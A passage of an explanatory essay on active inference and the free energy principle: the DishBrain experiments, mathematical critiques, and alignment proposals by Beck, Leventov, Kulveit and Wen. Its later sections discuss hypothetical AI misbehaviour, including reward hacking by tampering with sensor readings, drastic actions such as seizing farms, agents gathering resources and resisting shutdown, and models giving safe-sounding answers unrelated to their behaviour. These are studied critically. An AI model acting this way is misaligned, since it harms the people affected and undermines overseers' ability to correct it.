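He also said that a clean result would not change his mind. He argued that the cortex is an intricate machine for learning, and that neurons in a dish are like a car taken apart and shaken in a dumpster, where seeing one wheel roll tells you little about how the engine works. Even if the cultures did learn, he would guess that they were responding to the different electrical waveforms, not to unpredictability. In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues replaced both kinds of feedback with silence. The cultures still did better than cultures given no feedback at all,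 but they did not improve significantly over time. Unpredictability may therefore matter, but the clear learning effect appeared only when the waveforms also differed. Kagan and colleagues call their findings on surprise supportive but "not conclusive".

Byrnes's last objection is that supporters can't use two meanings of "surprise" at once. To answer the dark room problem, they say that surprise includes states such as hunger, not just input that is hard to predict. But DishBrain is supposed to show neurons avoiding input precisely because it is hard to predict.

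The DishBrain group has since compared its cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cultures did better when the algorithms had only 70 episodes of training, about as many rallies as a culture plays in a session. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs far more training than that. The comparison measures speed of learning and does not test whether active inference explains the learning. Leventov had already conceded that a form of reinforcement learning would describe the cultures equally well.

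### Whether the mathematics holds

Byrnes and Leventov both accepted the principle as mathematically true and argued about whether it was useful. One commenter on Byrnes's post was less sure it was true. They had spent a lot of time with the primary sources and had not found the principle stated and proved the way a textbook would present Noether's theorem.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), later published in *Entropy*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had examined the proof in one of Friston's early papers. They found that the literature used two definitions of a Markov blanket. Under the first, the outside acts on the inside only through the blanket. Under the second, the inside and outside are statistically independent, given the blanket, in the system's long-run behaviour. They constructed some systems that satisfy only the first definition and others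 that satisfy only the second.

They then gave a counterexample to the lemma meant to show that the inside of such a system moves as if it were minimising free energy. They concluded that Friston had not sufficiently justified interpreting this movement as Bayesian inference. They left open whether someone could repair the argument, and noted that their results do not affect work that simply assumes an agent minimises free energy. Active inference software makes this assumption.

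Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes cites on the tautology and thanks for trying to explain the principle to him, has both criticised the principle and worked with its proponents. He co-wrote the VERSES white paper. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, is a critique based on simple linear systems. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replied that the critique had found a real ambiguity in the equations but misinterpreted how surprise relates to free energy. They also credited it with improving the field's understanding of the principle. Millidge later co-wrote a paper with Ramstead and Friston developing the theory, so his criticism did not mean he rejected the whole programme. Leventov points out that Friston and colleagues reformulated the principle in 2022, and that objections to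 earlier versions may not apply to the new one.

An objection from the alignment researcher Abram Demski has held up less well. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument that Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument treats the world as a network of variables, one for each place and moment, and a Markov blanket as a fixed set of these variables. If a cat may go left or right depending on what it hears, no fixed set surrounds only the cat. A modeller could add a variable for "the cat, wherever it is", but would first have to identify the cat as an agent, which is what the blanket was meant to help do.

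A commenter replied that the variables need not be tied to places. For example, the temperature of the cat's skin is a valid variable even though the skin moves. Demski accepted this and marked the post "no longer endorsed". A smaller problem remains. Researchers want a boundary that separates an agent's inputs from its outputs, but variables defined this freely may no longer show what causes what.

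The mathematics of choosing actions also has gaps. Champion and colleagues compared four common forms of expected free energy. The other three can be derived from the form that scores predicted observations against preferred ones, though two of them only as upper bounds. But nobody has rigorously justified that form. The form that scores hidden states has a justification, but only one of the others can be derived from it.

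The two kinds of preference can also conflict. Suppose a sensor reads "warm" 60% of the time in a warm room and 40% of the time in a cold one, and the designer wants the agent to see "warm" 80% of the time. Even a room that is always warm gives only 60%. Reaching 80% would require the room to be warm with probability 2 and cold with probability −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference programs avoid this conflict by using only one kind of preference. But the designer has to choose which kind, and can't assume that the other would produce the same behavior.

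### What the votes show

Leventov's reply to Byrnes has 28 karma, which is LessWrong's total of readers' up and down votes. Leventov suspected that people had upvoted Byrnes's post because they already thought the free energy principle was "bullshit". A commenter more or less confirmed this, saying that Byrnes's post was valuable because it made widely shared doubts public, and that this made up for a few wrong ideas about the principle. Upvotes given for that reason are weak evidence that the voters checked the argument.

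A low score also doesn't show that readers rejected a view. Leventov's LessWrong profile lists 20 posts from June 2023 to June 2025, with scores from 3 to 35. His reply to Byrnes scored higher than 17 of them. Comment counts measure something different from scores. His post on the harms of AI romantic partners has 76 comments and 26 points. Another, refining the active inference account of agency, has 16 points, so readers apparently liked it well enough, but it has no comments.

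## Alignment proposals built on active inference

An active inference agent pursues whatever prior preferences its designers give it, so anyone who wants to use the theory for alignment has to decide where those preferences should come from. VERSES mostly left this question open. Some individual researchers have tried to answer it, usually without building anything.

### Copying people, then changing a little

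Jeff Beck, who had defended the free energy principle as a definition of an agent, made the most specific suggestion in the comments on Byrnes's post (LessWrong, *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*). He started from a familiar worry about reinforcement learning, that a powerful system told to end world hunger might do it by killing everyone.

Beck's remedy has two stages. First, engineers observe how people make decisions in some field and record how often each combination of action and outcome occurs. They use this distribution as an agent's prior preferences and train the agent to reproduce it, so that on average it behaves as people do. Second, they slightly raise the frequencies of some outcomes they want more often, and train another agent to match the new outcome frequencies while taking each action as often as before. Active inference agents usually have preferences only over outcomes,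 but Beck adds preferences over actions to keep the agent from using drastic means.

In this invented example, a relief agency makes one decision a month for each district, and the table shows each combination as a share of all its decisions.

| Action | Record: hunger fell | Record: hunger did not fall | New target: hunger falls | New target: hunger does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send food | 30% | 20% | 33% | 17% |
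| Send cash | 20% | 10% | 21% | 9% |
| Wait | 5% | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 60% | 40% |

Under the new target, the agent still sends food half the time, sends cash 30% of the time and waits 20% of the time. It can get from 55% to 60% only by choosing better times and places for each action. That limits how much it can improve, and Beck acknowledged that some outcome distributions can't be reached. He suggested finding the reachable ones by making a small change, retraining, and repeating.

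The table has no row for seizing every farm in the country, because the agency has never done that. The scheme's main attraction is that the agent will avoid any action to which the target gives zero probability, since any plan that might include it has infinite divergence from the target. But no finite record proves that an action never happens, and engineers would often give unseen actions a small probability instead of zero. Suppose the target allows farm seizures in one decision per thousand, and the agent carries them out in one per hundred but otherwise copies people exactly. Its divergence is only about 0.014, well below the gap of 0.105 between the two heating plans in the earlier example, so matching averages is a poor safeguard against rare disasters.

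Beck said the first agent would be "weakly equivalent" to the average human. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) call two systems weakly equivalent if their boundaries have the same long-run statistics, and strongly equivalent if the way those boundaries change over time also has the same statistics. A weakly equivalent relief agency could therefore match every figure in the table and still concentrate all its waiting in one season.

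Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that labels each small part of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. This was not a test of the proposal. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow things that move or exchange matter with their surroundings, which was the difficulty with the cat in Demski's argument. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a standard chaotic system. A similar method might one day help to decide which variables count as a person's actions, though people are much harder to label than these systems.

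The commenter is very probably the Jeff Beck whom the paper lists at Noumenal Labs and Duke University. Beck described the same plan, including the hunger example, in a January 2026 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026). He did not present it as a VERSES plan in either place.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes said he generally favoured making AIs that follow human norms and take human-typical actions, provided they can still do research at a human level. But he doubted that anyone could get the necessary distribution from observing people.

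He argued that most human actions are invisible because they are mental, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory. Even visible actions are hard to extract from data, since an observer may not know whether someone moved an arm deliberately or was jostled. In the invented example, the record would include shipments of food but none of the thinking behind them. An agent could match the record perfectly and still think in any way, including ways its designers would object to.

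Byrnes also pointed out that the outcomes people most want from advanced AI have never happened. Nobody can record how often humans use a gadget that does not exist yet, for example. This objection is the hardest to get around, because a recorded frequency of zero rules out both seizing farms and planting a new kind of crop. Designers could add a broader category such as "try something new", but it would cover dangerous actions as well as useful ones.

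His remaining objection was that understanding the world better than humans do requires trial and error like that in reinforcement learning. Active inference agents have a reason to explore, because gaining information improves their score. But Beck's second agent has to take each action as often as humans do, which limits how much it can experiment.

Byrnes then asked whether the same source code could be both a reinforcement learning agent and a free energy agent, depending on how one looked at it. Beck answered that the two are "more or less equivalent in terms of expressive power", and that each can be mapped onto the other with a suitable choice of reward function and inference method. A reinforcement learner needs a reward for each combination of observation and action, while a free energy agent needs only the long-run frequencies of those combinations. Under certain assumptions, the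 frequencies determine a unique reward, and an agent that optimises the reward will produce a set of frequencies.

If he is right, the safety advantage comes from taking the target from human behaviour and changing it in small steps, not from active inference itself. A team using reinforcement learning could do both. Beck came close to saying this in the interview, where he recommended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. He said he likes to call it active inference "because it's really similar".

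Beck claimed one practical advantage for the free energy version. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how people reason. If a woman carries an umbrella on a sunny day, she may wrongly expect rain or just like carrying umbrellas, and her behaviour alone doesn't reveal which. The usual method assumes that she draws the best possible conclusions from her evidence. An agent that copies the frequencies can avoid the question, but it returns in the second stage, when someone has to decide which outcomes people would want more of.

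Byrnes ended by comparing Beck's design with one based on reinforcement learning. He was confident that a reinforcement learning design could reach general intelligence, because he thinks the human brain works that way, but he did not know how to make such a system care about human norms. Beck's design supposedly made this easy, but Byrnes doubted that anyone could write a general AI that way. Beck's comment history shows no further reply.

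In the interview, Beck said he worried more about malicious people than about AI going rogue, because algorithms "simply do what they are told", though he first said that the subject was well outside his expertise. Many alignment researchers would disagree, since they worry that training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its designers specified. Beck's method might improve the specification, but it doesn't address that problem.

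### Shared beliefs and shared goals

Leventov instead bases his hopes for alignment on the idea that humans and AIs who share a model of the world and methods of reasoning will largely agree on goals. He holds that a goal is a belief about the future. If that is right, whatever settles disagreements about beliefs should also settle many disagreements about goals.

One reply to this pointed to zero-sum conflicts. Two people on a sinking ship may agree about everything, including that the lifeboat has one seat left, and both still want it. Work by Champion and colleagues helps explain why. Once a designer separates the agent's forecast from its target, evidence can correct the forecast but not the target. Leventov's view is more convincing for the many disputes in which both sides want similar things but disagree about how to get them.

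His Gaia Network proposal of December 2023 would link probabilistic models from many contributors into large-scale shared models that people and AIs could consult before acting. It resembles the network in the VERSES white paper, and the lifeboat objection applies to both. A road sensor and a delivery van can share a model of whether a bridge is closed, but that doesn't settle who should cross first when it opens.

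### How goals get into a predictive mind

Jan Kulveit has mostly used active inference to analyse minds, not to design them. In a 2018 LessWrong post, he argued that the human mind may be a collection of competing agents. In many alignment proposals, an AI infers what a person wants and then helps them get it. If the agents within a person want different things, there may be no single set of wants for the AI to infer.

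In the comments, Kulveit discussed why a brain that predicts and acts would pursue food or status. Friston's answer is that a creature has to keep to its characteristic states, but Kulveit gave only a 10% probability to this being the complete explanation. He guessed that evolution had inserted small goal-directed parts deep in the brain's layers of prediction, where they compete with one another over abstract quantities. He gave that picture an 80% probability, and gave 60% to active inference being a basic mechanism in the brain.

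A commenter thought the theory added little to the argument. A predictive model can be extended to action in many ways, and at least one of them exactly reproduces ordinary maximisation of expected utility, so the theory doesn't predict any particular human failing. Kulveit predicted that people will tend to act in ways that prove their own models right, even when this harms them. The commenter replied that social animals have other reasons to want to look right, and suggested an experiment with a solitary species. A researcher would give an animal false feedback that it was doing worse at a task than it was, and then correct the feedback. If the animal went back to where it had wrongly believed itself to be, that would support Kulveit. The commenter admitted that even this result could have other explanations.

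The commenter was also less troubled by the conclusion, because if the mind is a set of agents with their own utility functions, an AI could look for a fair compromise between them. The commenter thought this might be easier than making sense of one incoherent agent.

Kulveit was one of the alignment researchers most sympathetic to active inference, but he did not think it made an agent safe. In the same thread, he wrote that an active inference agent with unlimited computing power would be as frightening as a perfectly rational utility maximiser. He was not discussing VERSES, which had not yet made its safety case.

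He gave Filan a fuller account of where human goals come from, again as a guess. Animals already had simple control circuits for things like body temperature and hunger, and evolution connected a general predictive brain to them. DNA has room to specify that an animal should seek food and a mate, but not which career a person should choose. People learn the rest, and some of their learned expectations work as goals. If this is right, fixing a few preferences in an AI would not settle what it will pursue, because much of that will depend on what it learns.

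Filan asked how the theory distinguishes the jobs of eyes and hands. If someone predicts that they will see a cup in their hand, looking at a nearby picture of a cup shouldn't count as success. A designer who gives an agent preferences over observations has a similar problem, because the agent could satisfy them by changing what its sensors report. This looks like a form of reward hacking, which VERSES had suggested its agents might avoid. Preferences over hidden states would help, but only as long as the agent's beliefs about those states remained accurate.

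### Language models as unusual active inference agents

Kulveit and his colleagues applied active inference to existing AI in their December 2023 paper, *Predictive Minds*. Kulveit told Filan that the paper was partly a response to the "simulators" view on the Alignment Forum, which treats language models as systems that can imitate many characters by predicting text. He thought alignment researchers had been reinventing concepts from active inference under other names.

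The paper examines how far language models fit active inference. During initial training, a model learns to predict text, much as a brain predicts sensory input, but it takes no actions. After release, its outputs affect the world because people post them online or act on them, and some of those effects may appear in the text used to train a later model. This feedback loop takes months or longer and may never close, whereas a person who moves a hand sees it move immediately. Kulveit regarded the lack of a fast loop as the main difference between language models and active inference agents, and the paper also considers what would happen if the loop became tighter.

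Active inference raises the concern that once a system can act and see the results, it can make its predictions come true instead of improving them, as in Kulveit's example of the cup of tea.

Today's agents have the fast feedback that Kulveit said was missing. A coding agent, for example, runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else within seconds, so what it perceives depends on what it has just done. Learning from those actions is still slow, because the model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works and developers update them in later training. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks rather than for predicting accurately. Training may therefore give agents less incentive to make their predictions come true than Kulveit's framework implies, and reward seems the more likely source of trouble.

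### Writing the preferences in English

Language models also let developers state an agent's preferences in ordinary words. Wen (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposes doing this for the whole agent in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*. Wen points out that active inference programs usually store their beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers, which in a complex environment are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network. This counts against VERSES's transparency argument, although VERSES also planned to label its variables.

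In Wen's design, a language model writes down what it expects to observe, what its actions will change, what it prefers and what it assumes at the start. It reasons in words about two mathematically equivalent formulas for free energy, without calculating a number, and repeats the process until the two interpretations agree. Disagreement would reveal a mistake, but agreement is less informative because the same model produces both interpretations and may make the same error twice.

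Wen lists three safety mechanisms:

- **Separate beliefs and preferences.** Both are in plain language, so a person can read and correct either one.
- **Limits on effort.** The agent takes account of its resources. It might set a puzzle aside after 15 minutes and a million tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes.
- **A hierarchy of agents.** Human values sit at the top and preferences pass downwards. An error in a lower agent can't spread unless a higher one approves it, and several agents can check an important decision.

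The first mechanism works only if the written preferences actually drive the agent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a rival approach, trains a model using a written set of principles, and Wen warns that the model might learn to give safe-sounding answers that have little to do with its behaviour. The same could happen with the first mechanism, and Wen concedes that research on the inner workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes them transparent.

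The hierarchy has a weakness too. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences to help the system reduce them. Wen would put unchangeable safety constraints in the starting prompts, but even if the wording stays fixed, the new agents still have to interpret it.

Wen also expects the agents to develop some habits that alignment researchers worry about, such as gathering resources and protecting themselves, and recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents due for removal. As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to state such goals openly as extensions of their original preferences. Wen argues elsewhere that minimising surprise makes an agent responsive to correction. But it could equally make an agent resist correction, since one that expects to keep running might treat a shutdown as a surprise to prevent.

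The paper reports no results, and Wen describes the work as conceptual. The paper proposes testing the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The tests would measure whether agents respond to human feedback during a task, how far they drift from their original constraints, and how closely their reasoning appears to resemble a human's. The first two measures would provide useful evidence, although an agent solving grid puzzles has little to gain by resisting correction.
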